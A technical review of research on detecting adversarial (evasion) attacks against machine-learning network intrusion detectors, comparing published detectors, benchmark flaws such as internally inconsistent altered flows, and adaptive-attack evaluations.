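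Suppose four of five detectors detect nothing unusual in a flow and give it a 0.4 probability of being adversarial, while the fifth detects the altered features and gives 0.99. A majority vote labels the flow clean. Averaging gives 0.52, which only just counts as adversarial, while Dempster-Shafer gives 0.95.

Dempster-Shafer was the best rule overall in the parallel design. Its average score across all combinations of training and test data was 81.9% on NSL-KDD, compared with 73.7% for the best single detector. On CIC-IDS2017 the gain was much smaller, from 87.0% to 88.7%. Combining the three detectors on the serial classifier made little difference on either dataset, because the detectors' outputs were mostly the same.

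The parallel design scored higher than the serial one, but the two were tested on different altered flows. In the parallel experiments, the attacks ran separately against each group's network. The resulting changes may have been easier to detect, since on CIC-IDS2017 a single parallel detector trained on CW scored 94% against CW, while the best serial one scored 73%.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

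The table gives TAD's scores for the parallel design with the Dempster-Shafer rule. Each cell has the percentage for CIC-IDS2017 first and NSL-KDD second.

| Trained on | Tested on FGSM | Tested on PGD | Tested on CW | Tested on DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 95.4 | 51.1 / 51.0 | 69.4 / 86.8 |
| PGD | 100.0 / 93.5 | 100.0 / 99.1 | 51.3 / 51.1 | 70.1 / 79.2 |
| CW | 99.4 / 61.4 | 95.9 / 54.3 | 96.4 / 93.1 | 89.1 / 80.0 |
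| DeepFool | 99.8 / 80.8 | 99.5 / 72.3 | 75.4 / 52.7 | 98.0 / 100.0 |
| All four | 99.9 / 98.2 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 88.4 / 88.9 | 91.7 / 99.7 |

The paper calls these figures detection rates and defines them as recall, which is the same as the true-positive rate. But it also explains that a detector which labels almost everything clean gets 50%, when its true-positive rate would be close to zero. The figures must be something like accuracy on test sets that are half clean and half altered. For an accuracy $A$ on such a set,

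$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 2A - 1$$

The detector trained on FGSM had an accuracy of 51.1% against CW on CIC-IDS2017, so its true-positive rate was only 2.2 percentage points higher than its false-positive rate. This is hardly better than flagging flows at random. The 51.1% accuracy does not mean that the detector caught half the attacks.

When the training and test attacks were the same, the average score was 98.6% on CIC-IDS2017 and 98.0% on NSL-KDD. When they differed, it fell to 83.4% and 71.5%. These lower averages are raised by pairing FGSM with PGD, since the two attacks are similar and a detector trained on one easily detects the other. Without those pairs, the averages are 80.1% and 67.0%, where 50% is chance.

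The detector's high scores on the attack it was trained on show that it recognises that attack's traces, but those traces may have little to do with fooling a classifier. They could include the uniform size of FGSM's changes, or non-zero values in columns that are all zeros in the original CIC-IDS2017 table, since Debicha and colleagues don't report removing those columns.

Training on a harder attack doesn't reliably produce a detector that works on other attacks. On CIC-IDS2017, the detector trained on CW did well against every attack, which suggests that learning to spot small changes also helps it spot large ones. On NSL-KDD, the detector trained on CW scored only 61.4% against FGSM and 54.3% against PGD.

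The paper's baseline uses two intrusion classifiers, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial flows with their correct labels, and flags a flow as adversarial if their predictions differ. TAD had a higher overall average than this baseline on both datasets, 88.7% against 74.1% on CIC-IDS2017 and 81.9% against 71.7% on NSL-KDD, but these averages include results for attacks seen in training. The baseline beat TAD against CW in all six cases where neither had trained on CW. For example, with FGSM training on CIC-IDS2017, the baseline scored 70.6% and TAD scored 51.1%.

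The exact scores are uncertain. Debicha and colleagues checked each classifier on the test data every ten epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the best version. They evaluated the detectors in the same way, and this practice inflates the scores. The results for one parallel detector on CIC-IDS2017 are also inconsistent. After training on all four attacks, it scored 93.5%, 97.3%, 50.0% and 53.7% on them separately, but 50.0% on an equal mixture of them, where the expected score is their average, about 74%. The individual scores may come from different training runs or samples.

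### An attack that respects more of the rules

FGSM and CW can produce flows whose columns contradict each other. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector on an attack meant to avoid this. The attack directly changes only a flow's duration, outgoing packet count and outgoing bytes, moving them towards the average for benign traffic, and adjusts totals and rates to match. The data are ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT, two datasets of traffic from networks of internet-connected devices. The attacker trains a substitute classifier on separate data and knows nothing about the detector.

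The defence has 13 small detectors, each using a single feature. It weights their outputs by the share of adversarial flows that each one detected in a preliminary test. This weighting is risky because a detector that flagged every flow would get the highest weight, and the paper doesn't report a false-positive rate. A single-feature detector also can't detect contradictions between features.

Without the defence, the intrusion classifiers caught 49% to 64% of the altered attacks on average, depending on the type of classifier. With the defence and the Dempster-Shafer rule, they caught 63% to 74% on average. The average gains were 10 to 19 percentage points, although the paper describes the improvement as more than 20%. A simpler baseline, a single classifier trained directly on adversarial flows, did almost as well except when the models were decision trees.

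With a weighted average instead of Dempster-Shafer, the detection rate for one pair of models fell from 50% to 39%. An extra filter can't undo the classifier's own alarms, so this drop should be impossible if the defence only filters traffic before the classifier sees it. The figures for the defended system may therefore be for the detectors alone.

The detectors were trained and tested on the same attack, yet they performed much worse than TAD did on attacks used in its training. The more consistent flows may explain this, but the datasets, features and detectors also differed.

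### Learning from benign traffic

A model can also learn what unaltered traffic looks like and flag anything that doesn't fit. It isn't trained on any attack, so every altered flow is unfamiliar to it. Hashemi and Keller (2020), in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used this approach for RePO ("Reconstruction from Partial Observation"), an intrusion classifier designed to flag malicious traffic whether or not anyone has altered it.

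An ordinary autoencoder can become so good at copying its input that it reproduces attacks as well as benign traffic. RePO makes the task harder by hiding 75% of the features at random and training the network $F$ to restore them:

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|F(x_i \odot r_i)-x_i\|^2$$

Here $r_i$ is a random mask of zeros and ones that multiplies the features of flow $x_i$. A mask can hide the features needed to recognise a benign flow, so an improved version, RePO+, runs each flow through the network with 100 different masks, splits the errors into five groups, and adds up the smallest error from each group.

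Hashemi and Keller trained RePO on the 529,481 flows from Monday in CIC-IDS2017, all of them benign, and tested it on the flows from Tuesday to Friday. Splitting by day avoids the near-copies that a random split puts in both the training and test sets. They left out web attacks because detecting them requires packet contents. They also built a version that reads sequences of 20 packets instead of flow records.

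The table gives the average share of malicious traffic caught across 11 attack types. BiGAN and DAGMM are other intrusion models that learn from benign traffic.

| Model | Unaltered attacks, 1% FPR | Altered attacks, 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| RePO+ on flows | 25.5% | 47.0% |
| BiGAN on flows | 15.1% | 35.7% |
| DAGMM on flows | 4.9% | 35.2% |
| RePO+ on packets | 34.8% | 62.1% |
| Kitsune on packets | 5.7% | 16.6% |

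The false-positive rate here is the share of benign traffic flagged as malicious. The models seem to do better against altered attacks only because the threshold is looser. Hashemi and Keller loosened it because the rival models caught so few attacks at a 1% false-positive rate that disguising the attacks could hardly lower their detection rates. (The two Kitsune figures are for different versions of the system, whichever did better at each threshold.) At a 10% false-positive rate, altering the packets lowered RePO+'s detection rate by 2.4 percentage points and Kitsune's by 26.7.

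The attacker in this test has a copy of the model with all its parameters and can change delays, split packets and insert fake ones. RePO is both the classifier and the defence, so this attacker knows more than TAD's does. But the attack procedure comes from earlier work on models without random masks, so it wasn't designed to overcome them.

Two adversarial detectors follow the same general idea. Peng and colleagues built one from a BiGAN, in which a generator learns to produce realistic data while a second network learns to tell that data from real examples. RePO's comparison uses a different BiGAN, by Zenati and colleagues, that detects intrusions, so its scores don't apply to Peng and colleagues' detector. NIDS-DA (2025), by Vivek Kumar and colleagues, uses deep autoencoders to detect altered flows that still work as attacks.

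Unlike RePO, this kind of adversarial detector needs ordinary attacks as well as benign traffic in its training data. Otherwise, it would tend to flag ordinary attacks as adversarial.

### Windows of packets

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) presents two detectors built for an attack framework called PANDA. PANDA turns 235 consecutive packets into a black-and-white image. Each row is one packet, written as 235 bits, and the first 32 bits give the time since the previous packet. An autoencoder trained on benign traffic then labels the packets malicious if it reproduces the image badly. The attack applies one FGSM step to only the 32 timing columns.

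The first detector, called RLD, measures how much of the autoencoder's error falls in those columns:

$$S = \frac{\text{error in the 32 timing columns}}{\text{error in all 235 columns}}$$

If the error were spread evenly, $S$ would be 32/235, or 0.136. RLD flags a window if $S$ is at least 0.16. The second detector, FPC, uses a small autoencoder trained on the timing bits of clean traffic and flags windows that the autoencoder reproduces badly.

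The experiments used traffic from household devices such as cameras and smart speakers, with port scans, service detection and ARP spoofing (a way of impersonating another machine on a local network). The attacker didn't know about the detectors, which the paper compares only with each other.

| Detector | Clean windows | Wrongly flagged | Altered windows | Missed | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
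| RLD | 39,058 | 2 | 39,058 | 111 | 99.7% |
| FPC | 1,342 | 1 | 1,342 | 19 | 98.6% |

On a smart light bulb, RLD caught only 28% of altered port-scan windows and 24% of altered service-detection windows. These two cases barely affect its pooled rate because RLD missed 111 altered windows in total, which means the two cases can include no more than about 154 of the 39,058.

RLD was also tested on an attack that is easy to detect. A real image contains only zeros and ones, but the attack moves each timing bit by up to 0.5, which turns many of them into 0.5. No real packet could produce that value, so a simple check for fractions would find these windows without an autoencoder.

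FPC avoids this shortcut because it reads altered traffic that Bunzel and Siwakoti had saved as packets and reloaded. But saving the packets rounds their times to whole microseconds, which mostly undid the attack. The intrusion model's error on the altered windows returned almost to its level on the original malicious traffic. FPC was therefore tested largely on windows that no longer fooled the model, and it may have detected traces of the conversion itself.

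Neither detector was trained on altered traffic, but both depend on knowledge of the attack because they were designed to check exactly the columns that PANDA changes. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker who changed other fields might evade both. They tested only this type of FGSM attack, so the near-perfect scores are comparable to TAD's results on a familiar attack.

### Repeated queries

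An attacker who can't see inside the classifier may send it many slightly different flows and watch which ones get through. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras look for this pattern as part of TIKI-TAKA, a framework described in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*. Their detector assesses the source address of the flows, so a flow that looks normal by itself can still contribute to an alarm.

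A neural network reduces each flow to three numbers. It learns to place a flow close to a copy of itself with random noise added and far from unrelated flows. The detector keeps up to 500 recent flows from each address and calculates the average distance from a new flow to its 200 nearest neighbours among them. A very small average means the address has sent many near-copies, and the system can block that address.

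Zhang and colleagues tested a query detector on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 against five query-based attacks, which could change each of 22 features, mostly related to timing, by up to 20%. The baseline was the same set of classifiers, already retrained on adversarial flows, without the detector. On the task of separating benign from malicious traffic, adding the detector reduced the attacks' average success rates from 16–18% to about 6% for four of them and to zero for the fifth, NES.

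Most of the remaining successes took a single query because the classifier had already mislabelled the original flow, so these flows aren't adversarial under the stricter definition.

The detector raised the alarm at the 201st query for four attacks and by the 208th for the fifth. It can't react sooner because it needs 200 earlier flows for comparison, so an attack that takes fewer queries could finish undetected. One of the five, Pointwise, needed an average of only 158 queries against a combination of three classifiers in an earlier test without retraining or query detection. An attacker who practises on a substitute classifier may not need to send the real one any test queries.

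The reported false-positive rate is zero, but Zhang and colleagues measured it on streams simulated from the training set. If these streams mixed flows from many machines, they would be more varied than traffic from a single address. A device that checks for updates every minute sends hundreds of nearly identical flows, and so does an ordinary port scan. The attacks also did not try to avoid the query detector.

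### The missing test on a new attack

TIKI-TAKA's query detector has the broadest cross-attack result among these designs, since it was trained on random noise and then detected five attacks that were not in its training data. But it only applies to attacks that send many similar queries. TAD's matrix is more informative for detectors that classify single flows, although it omits the most realistic case, in which a network's owner trains a detector on every known attack and then encounters a new one. TAD trained each detector on either one attack or all four, so it never tested a detector trained on several attacks against one left out of the training set.

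Such a test could use TAD's existing data. If either FGSM or PGD were held out of training, the other would have to be too, because training on one is almost the same as training on the other. CW would be the hardest choice for the new attack, since TAD's combined detectors scored at most 75.4% against it after training on a single other attack.

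## Checks on whether altered flows could be real traffic

Suppose a flow has 1,000 bytes and lasts 2 seconds, so its row gives a rate of 500 bytes per second. An attack changes the duration to 2.5 seconds and leaves the rate alone. If the classifier now labels the flow benign, the benchmark counts a successful evasion. But 1,000 bytes in 2.5 seconds is 400 bytes per second, so no sequence of packets could have produced this row. One line of arithmetic finds the contradiction. With rate $R$, duration $D$ and total bytes $B$, the check flags a row if

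$$\left|\frac{R D}{B}-1\right| > \tau$$

The tolerance $\tau$ allows for rounding. If it is 0.001, the original row passes with a value of 0 and the altered row fails with 0.25.

An adversarial-example detector may score well on altered flows whose numbers contradict each other because it reacts to the contradiction, perhaps indirectly. It might still miss an altered flow whose numbers agree, and a single score for the whole test set can't separate the two cases.

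### Why real traffic has no such contradictions

An attacker on a real network changes packets rather than flow records. The defender's software then calculates each flow's duration, byte count and rate from those packets, so the three agree whatever the attacker sends. In deployment, the arithmetic check would catch only software faults and tampering with the flow records.

Any detector that depends on contradictions between columns could catch 95% of altered flows in a benchmark but hardly any on a network. Checking for these contradictions is therefore almost useless as a defence, but it is very useful for measuring how many of a benchmark's altered rows could never occur in real traffic.

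### Kinds of constraint

An altered row has to satisfy several kinds of constraint before it could describe an attack that someone carried out:

| Constraint | Example of a violation | What a tester needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed columns | The attack changes the size of the server's replies | The original row |
| Valid ranges and whole numbers | 10.4 packets, or port 70,000 | The altered row |
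| Columns computed from others | The rate doesn't equal bytes divided by duration | The altered row and the formula |
| One-way changes | The attack shortens a message that must carry a fixed piece of code | The original row and knowledge of the attack |
| Preserved function | A denial-of-service flow no longer burdens the server | A test network on which to run the attack |

The altered row alone is enough to check only whether values are in range, whether counts are whole numbers, and whether computed columns match the columns they are computed from. A row can pass all of these checks and still describe an attack that no longer works.

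Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, gave an early formal statement of the problem. Their example was a loan applicant who falsifies a form to change a model's decision. For a row $x$ and a target label $t$, the attack looks for the change $r$ that solves

$$\min_r d(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=t \ \text{ and } \ x+r \in A$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $A$ is the set of valid and coherent rows, and $d$ measures how noticeable the change is, giving more weight to columns an expert would probably examine, such as income. The attack fooled the classifier about 95% of the time on three credit datasets and 86% on a fourth.

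In these experiments, however, $A$ only limited each column to the range between its lowest and highest values in the data. Ballet and colleagues treated whole-number columns as continuous and dropped unordered categories. The flow with the 2.5-second duration would fall within these limits, because 2.5 seconds and 500 bytes per second are both ordinary values.

Vitorino (2023), in *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection*, requires an altered flow to be valid and coherent. A valid flow obeys the constraints of a real network, and a coherent one also obeys the constraints of its type of attack. For example, Slowloris ties up a server by keeping connections open for a long time, so a flow with a very short duration could be valid but would not be a coherent Slowloris flow. Vitorino's generation method, A2PM, applies both sets of constraints, and in a case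 study its changes preserved validity and coherence on data from an office-type network and from internet-connected devices. Vitorino also stresses that a successful adversarial attack isn't guaranteed to be a successful cyber-attack. Keeping a flow's values typical of its attack type doesn't show that the attack still works.

Which columns must stay fixed depends on what the attacker controls. Zaro, who credits Pierazzi and colleagues with formalising the constraints on problem-space attacks, assumes that attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers. The attacks can therefore change 42 of the 82 features, but not statistics on the victim's packets, counts of TCP flags, the protocol or the initial window sizes.

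The rule still leaves some doubtful cases. Zaro counts the flow's overall rate as changeable, although the rate includes the victim's bytes and an attacker can influence it only partly. Fixed columns can also create contradictions. Almost every packet after the first in an ordinary TCP connection has the ACK flag. If an attack raises the number of forward packets from 10 to 14 but the ACK flag count stays fixed, the row describes four packets without the ACK flag they should have.

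### MANDA's "problem-space" attacks

Wang and colleagues follow four guidelines when they generate altered flows for testing MANDA. They leave alone the features that directly affect what a flow does, which by default means all categorical ones. They keep every changed value valid, they keep changes small, and they change correlated features consistently. For the changeable features, the last two guidelines become

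$$|x'_i - x_i| \le p R_i, \qquad x'_i = f_{ji}(x'_j)$$

where $R_i$ is the range of feature $i$, $p$ is the largest share of that range by which it may change, and $f_{ji}$ calculates feature $i$ from a correlated feature $j$.

The second formula can get rates wrong, because it calculates each feature from one other feature and a rate depends on two. Suppose an attack raises the bytes from 1,000 to 1,200 and the duration from 2 seconds to 2.5. The correct rate is 480 bytes per second, but a function of bytes alone, using the old duration, gives 600, and a function of duration alone, using the old byte count, gives 400. Wang and colleagues don't list the correlations they enforced on CIC-IDS2017, so it isn't clear whether their altered flows have correct rates.

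Wang and colleagues call a flow that follows the guidelines a "problem-space" adversarial example. They first describe a method with two steps, altering the row and then mapping it back to real traffic. In practice, they rely on restrictions on the row instead of the second step, and the paper describes no packets made from the altered rows. They acknowledge that such a flow may still be invalid or may have lost its malicious function. Their use of the term is therefore looser than in other work, where it refers to actual packets, files or programs.

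The restrictions made attacks much harder on one dataset and only slightly harder on the other. The table shows the percentage of attempts that fooled the classifier. The NSL-KDD figures come from converting the published accuracies with Wang and colleagues' formula.

| Largest change to a feature | NSL-KDD: FGSM / BIM / CW | CIC-IDS2017: FGSM / BIM / CW |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its range | 7 / 8 / 15 | 73 / 88 / 100 |
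| 5% | 29 / 34 / 53 | 85 / 90 / 100 |
| 10% | 38 / 42 / 62 | 87 / 93 / 100 |
| No restrictions | 97 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

The bottom row removes both the limit on size and the rules about which features may change, so the table can't show how much each contributed. The high success rates at 1% on CIC-IDS2017 are less surprising given that a 1% change in duration is large for a short flow. The longest flows in the dataset last about 120 seconds, so 1% of the duration range is about 1.2 seconds.

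Other research suggests that constraints give classifiers little protection. Sheatsley and colleagues adapted JSMA to obey network constraints and, according to Kumar and colleagues, found that the constraints did not significantly improve robustness. Apruzzese and colleagues tested realistic adversarial examples on several botnet classifiers and, according to Wang and colleagues, found that the examples were effective against every classifier. The CIC-IDS2017 results fit this conclusion better than the NSL-KDD results do. In another test on NSL-KDD, Wang and colleagues let the attack change only six of the 41 features, and 51 of 200 denial-of-service flows still fooled the classifier.

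### Choosing columns by correlation

Deciding by hand which features an attack may change takes expert knowledge. Kumar and colleagues automate the choice for NetDiffuser by looking for columns that are relatively independent of the others. They calculate the correlation $r_{ij}$ between every pair of columns and turn it into a distance:

$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{2(1-r_{ij})}$$

Two columns that rise and fall together perfectly are at distance 0, and two uncorrelated columns are at distance 1.41. A clustering algorithm then groups columns that are close together. The attack leaves the grouped columns alone and changes those that belong to no group. On CIC-IDS2017, this gave 30 changeable features out of 77. (The algorithm's printed listing swaps the names of the two groups, so anyone reimplementing it should follow the text.)

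Correlation measures only how well a straight line describes the relation between two columns, and it can miss an exact formula that involves a third. Here are four invented flows:

| Duration (seconds) | Bytes | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 3,000 |

Each flow's rate is exactly its bytes divided by its duration, but the correlation between duration and rate is zero. NetDiffuser's method would treat the two columns as unrelated and might change one without the other. It also places columns with a strong negative correlation furthest apart, at a distance of up to 2, even though one may completely determine the other.

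Kumar and colleagues concede that changing their example of an independent feature, the length of the shortest forward packet, can affect the average packet length. They argue that the dependence is weak enough for their purposes. It may be weak enough to preserve the overall appearance of the data, but a flow fails an arithmetic check if even one equation does not hold.

The diffusion model could introduce further contradictions. Its denoising steps rebuild the whole row, so the model has to reproduce the relations between columns from what it learned in training. It might give a rate of 392 where the correct figure is 400, which would look typical but fail a check with a 0.1% tolerance. Kumar and colleagues judge their generated flows by realism (a match with the distribution of real data), diversity and originality. Flows can match that distribution closely even when individual rows contain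 contradictions. Artifact did little better than chance against the generated flows on CIC-IDS2017, and an arithmetic check might have caught many of those it missed.

### Zaro's audit

Zaro measured how often altered flows contain values that contradict each other. The attacks already included some safeguards. After each change, the program moved out-of-range values back into the range found in the training data, rounded whole-number features, and kept each minimum no larger than the corresponding average and each average no larger than the corresponding maximum.

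Zaro also scaled the features logarithmically, so that a budget allows changes in proportion to a feature's size. For a typical feature, a budget of 0.05 allows a factor of about 1.18, enough to lengthen a 2-second flow to 2.36 seconds. Budgets of 0.2 and 0.5 allow factors of 1.9 and 5.

The audit covered eight identities, which are equations that CICFlowMeter's features satisfy by definition, such as the one for bytes per second. All eight held for every clean test flow. After the attacks, between 74% and 93% of altered flows broke an identity that involved a changed feature, depending on the attack and the budget. Even at a budget of 0.05, the share was 74% to 81%, because an exact equation fails when any of its terms changes independently of the others.

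These percentages are averages over the identities. If Zaro calculated a violation rate for each identity and then averaged the rates, the share of flows that broke at least one identity is at least as high as the reported average.

Zaro then reran most of the attacks with a repair step that recalculated the derived features after every change. The table shows the percentage of altered attack flows that each intrusion classifier still caught, without and with the repair. The FT-Transformer is a neural network designed for tabular data. SimBA is an attack that changes one feature at a time and keeps each change that lowers the classifier's score for "attack".

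| Classifier | Worst result at budgets up to 0.2: without / with repair | SimBA at budget 0.5: without / with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8 / 99.8 | 99.8 / 99.7 |
| XGBoost | 99.8 / 99.8 | 99.3 / 99.4 |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9 / 94.3 | 18.7 / 20.7 |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6 / 93.2 | 66.7 / 65.6 |

Zaro concludes that repair doesn't systematically weaken the attacks. Most of the evidence comes from the two neural networks, because so few altered flows evaded the tree-based classifiers before repair that there was almost nothing to weaken. The differences for SimBA at a budget of 0.5 were not statistically significant. At the smaller budgets, the share of attacks that evaded the 1D-CNN fell by more than a third, from 9.1% to 5.7%, while the share that evaded the FT-Transformer rose from 5.4% to 6.8%.

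Repair could even help some attacks. If an attack multiplies the bytes by 1.9 and divides the duration by 1.9, the correct rate is 3.6 times the original, which may exceed the change the budget would have allowed for the rate alone.

This experiment doesn't show how well adversarial detectors would work on repaired flows, because Zaro tested only intrusion classifiers. A wrong rate may hardly affect a classifier's output, which depends on signs of an attack such as a port scan, but it may be the main evidence an adversarial detector has that someone altered the flow. Repair could therefore make a detector far less effective without changing the classifiers' results. Running MANDA and Artifact on repaired and unrepaired versions of the same flows would test this.

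Repaired flows may still be impossible. As Zaro points out, satisfying eight equations doesn't guarantee that a real packet sequence could produce them, and generating attacks as packets would be a stronger test.

### The rule check as a baseline

A check of Zaro's eight identities would have caught roughly three quarters or more of the altered flows without flagging a single clean one. For a check that gives only a yes or a no, the AUC is

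$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1+\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{2}$$

With no false positives, a TPR of 74% gives an AUC of 0.87, and a TPR of 93% gives 0.965. Many published AUCs for learned detectors on CIC-IDS2017 are in the same range, although they come from different altered flows.

Every benchmark should therefore include a rule check as a baseline. If a learned detector can't outperform a few equations, the benchmark provides no evidence that it has learned anything more useful. Wang and colleagues noted that basic filtering rules would easily catch flows with broken correlations, but they used this as a reason to improve their attacks and compared MANDA only with Artifact. Kumar and colleagues tested the same two detectors, and the published comparisons for PASA and TAD also used other model-based methods. Zaro's audit comes closest to a rule check in this research, but it includes no adversarial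 detector.

The check can also be used to divide the test set into consistent and inconsistent flows. Suppose 800 of 1,000 altered flows are inconsistent, and a learned detector flags all 800 of them but only 50 of the 200 consistent flows. Its overall TPR is 85%, but its TPR on flows that could conceivably be real is only 25%. A benchmark should report both rates.

Such a check has to use the formulas that the flow software actually applied. Rosay and colleagues found 34 miscalculated features in the original CIC-IDS2017 table, so a textbook equation for packet lengths could fail on thousands of clean rows. Flows with a duration of zero also need separate treatment because their rates are undefined. The safest approach is to test each equation on clean training data and keep only those that hold.

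### When the formula is unknown

Many tables have columns that clearly depend on one another, but no formula that a tester could use to check the dependency. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) proposes ways to repair and measure altered rows in such tables. None of its three datasets is about network intrusions. They cover Twitter users whom annotators had labelled as hateful or not, intensive-care patients, and records of video streams.

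Their repair method trains a regression model on unaltered rows to predict a dependent column from all the others. Whenever the attack changes a row, the model predicts a new value for that column. They needed this only for four columns in the patient data. Two of these belong to a clinical scoring system, and the table lacks some of that system's inputs. The method can't handle circular dependencies between columns, and its values are only estimates. For flow records, where the formulas are known, recalculating the exact value is simpler and safer.

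To measure coherence, Itzhakev and colleagues train a separate anomaly detector for each class. If the classifier assigns an altered row to class 1, they compare the row only with unaltered rows from class 1. An altered flow that looks normal among all traffic might still look odd among benign flows. Artifact's density score also measures density within the predicted class.

The tests used two types of anomaly detector, an isolation forest and an autoencoder. The isolation forest splits the data repeatedly at random points and flags rows that need few splits to separate from the rest. The autoencoder flags rows whose error is more than two standard deviations above its average. Both had false-positive rates below 5% on every dataset.

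There were also two types of attack. The boundary attack and HopSkipJump send the classifier many queries, starting from a heavily changed row and moving it closer to the original. The transfer attacks fool a substitute neural network and send the result to the real classifier once. They choose which columns to change at random or by importance to a model. The table gives the approximate percentage of altered rows that fooled the classifier but were flagged by each detector, with the isolation forest first and the autoencoder second.

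| Attack | Twitter users | Intensive care | Video streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 100 / 50 | 95–97 / 50–78 | At most 25, autoencoder lower |
| HopSkipJump | 50 / 50 or less | 20–30 / rarely above 15 | Slightly lower than boundary |
| Transfer, random columns | 14–29 / 20–40 | 50–65 / low | Close to 0 |
| Transfer, important columns | 0–20 / 0–25 | Below 30 for both | Close to 0 |

The number of changed columns probably explains part of the pattern. On the Twitter data, the query attacks changed about 103 columns per row, and the transfer attacks about seven. The autoencoder's 50% detection rate for the boundary attack is misleading. All of its detections were in one of two equally sized classes, so it caught nearly every altered row in that class and none in the other.

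A low anomaly rate shows only that these detectors found nothing unusual, though Itzhakev and colleagues treat it as a sign of a coherent, high-quality attack. An isolation forest could easily miss the 2.5-second flow with the wrong rate, because each of the flow's values is common and only their combination is wrong.

The second measure uses SHAP values, which estimate how much each column contributed to the classifier's prediction. It flags a row if any contribution falls outside the range found in unaltered training rows of the predicted class. The results depended heavily on the classifier. For the boundary attack on the Twitter data, the measure flagged every altered row with one tree-based classifier and only 26% with another.

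Data preparation may have lowered all these detection rates. Before training, Itzhakev and colleagues kept only one column from each group with correlations above 90%, so an attack could no longer change one column in a group and leave the others alone. A traffic study could similarly drop every column that can be calculated from the rest. Each row would then contain the bytes and the duration but not the rate, so an attack could not make the three inconsistent.

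## Theory and tests with attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows that a defender compares each flow's rate with its bytes and duration can recalculate the rate and pass the check. Learned detectors may have the same weakness, because they learn to recognize traces left by FGSM or CW, and an attacker with a reason to remove those traces might be able to.

A test with a single attack gives only an upper bound on a detector's detection rate against the strongest possible attack. If the detector catches 95% of the flows that one attack produces, its rate against the strongest attack is at most 95%, and perhaps much lower. Researchers try to find out how much lower by using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the detector.

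### Ten image detectors re-examined

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten image detectors from seven papers, counting Artifact's density and uncertainty scores as two detectors. They tested each detector against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that the detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows its design and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the parameters and training data.

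The zero-knowledge tests used CW, which is stronger than the FGSM and JSMA attacks that some of the detectors' developers had used. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed. For example, the batch test based on maximum mean discrepancy couldn't distinguish 100 altered MNIST digits from clean ones, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images.

For the perfect-knowledge tests, they changed the attack's objective to penalise being detected as well as being classified correctly. The modified attack defeated all ten detectors. They also measured how much the attack had to change each image, because even a beatable detector is useful if it forces the attacker to make obvious changes. By this measure, five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. The table shows three of the results.

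| Detector and images | Against an unaware attacker | Average change needed: without detector / with detector, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Second network trained on clean and altered images (MNIST) | 98% accuracy | 2.05 / 2.31 |
| Network that reads the classifier's hidden layers (CIFAR-10) | Catches 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 / 0.227 |
| Artifact's density score (MNIST) | Detects CW | 2.05 / 3.81 |

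The first detector has the same basic design as TAD, and its accuracy is close to TAD's average on familiar attacks, but an informed attack beat it every time. The density score did best of the three, because people could begin to notice the changes needed to beat it. But on CIFAR-10 it failed even without an adaptive attack, because 80% of the altered images had a higher density than the originals.

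One of the ten detectors seemed to work on MNIST because of a quirk in the dataset. It used principal component analysis, which describes an image as a weighted combination of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the data. Altered digits had unusually large weights on the patterns that hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are nearly always zero in clean digits but not in altered ones. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference disappeared. The eight columns of zeros in the original CIC-IDS2017 table could mislead a benchmark in the same way, since an attacker who knew the detector would leave those columns unchanged.

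Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on Artifact's uncertainty score failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced the failure to how they had combined the classifier and the detector into one objective, and replaced the attack with one that worked. A failed adaptive attack is good evidence for a detector only if the testers have tried hard to find out why it failed.

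Carlini and Wagner proposed their procedure as a minimum standard for new detectors and warned against testing only on MNIST. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) reports that Carlini and Wagner's study and a 2020 study of adaptive attacks by Tramèr and colleagues completely broke many published detectors. Most of the detectors that Tramèr reviewed had been tested only against fixed attacks. Some developers had tried adaptive attacks, but probably not strong enough ones. One evaluation allowed changes to an MNIST digit larger than the average distance to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that much freedom could replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could catch, yet the developers reported missing at most 5% of altered digits.

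### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr proves that any detector robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$, although that classifier may be far too slow to use. Robust detection is therefore closer in difficulty to robust classification than it looks, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, while a classifier has to recover the right label.

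The proof treats the classifier and its detector as one system $f$, which either labels an input or rejects it, written $\bot$. The system is robust on a clean input $x$ with true label $y$ if

$$f(x)=y \quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat{x})\in\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ for every } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x,\hat{x})\le\epsilon$$

where $d$ measures distance. The condition covers every possible change within the budget, not just those that a particular attack finds. The system must also accept the clean input, because otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything.

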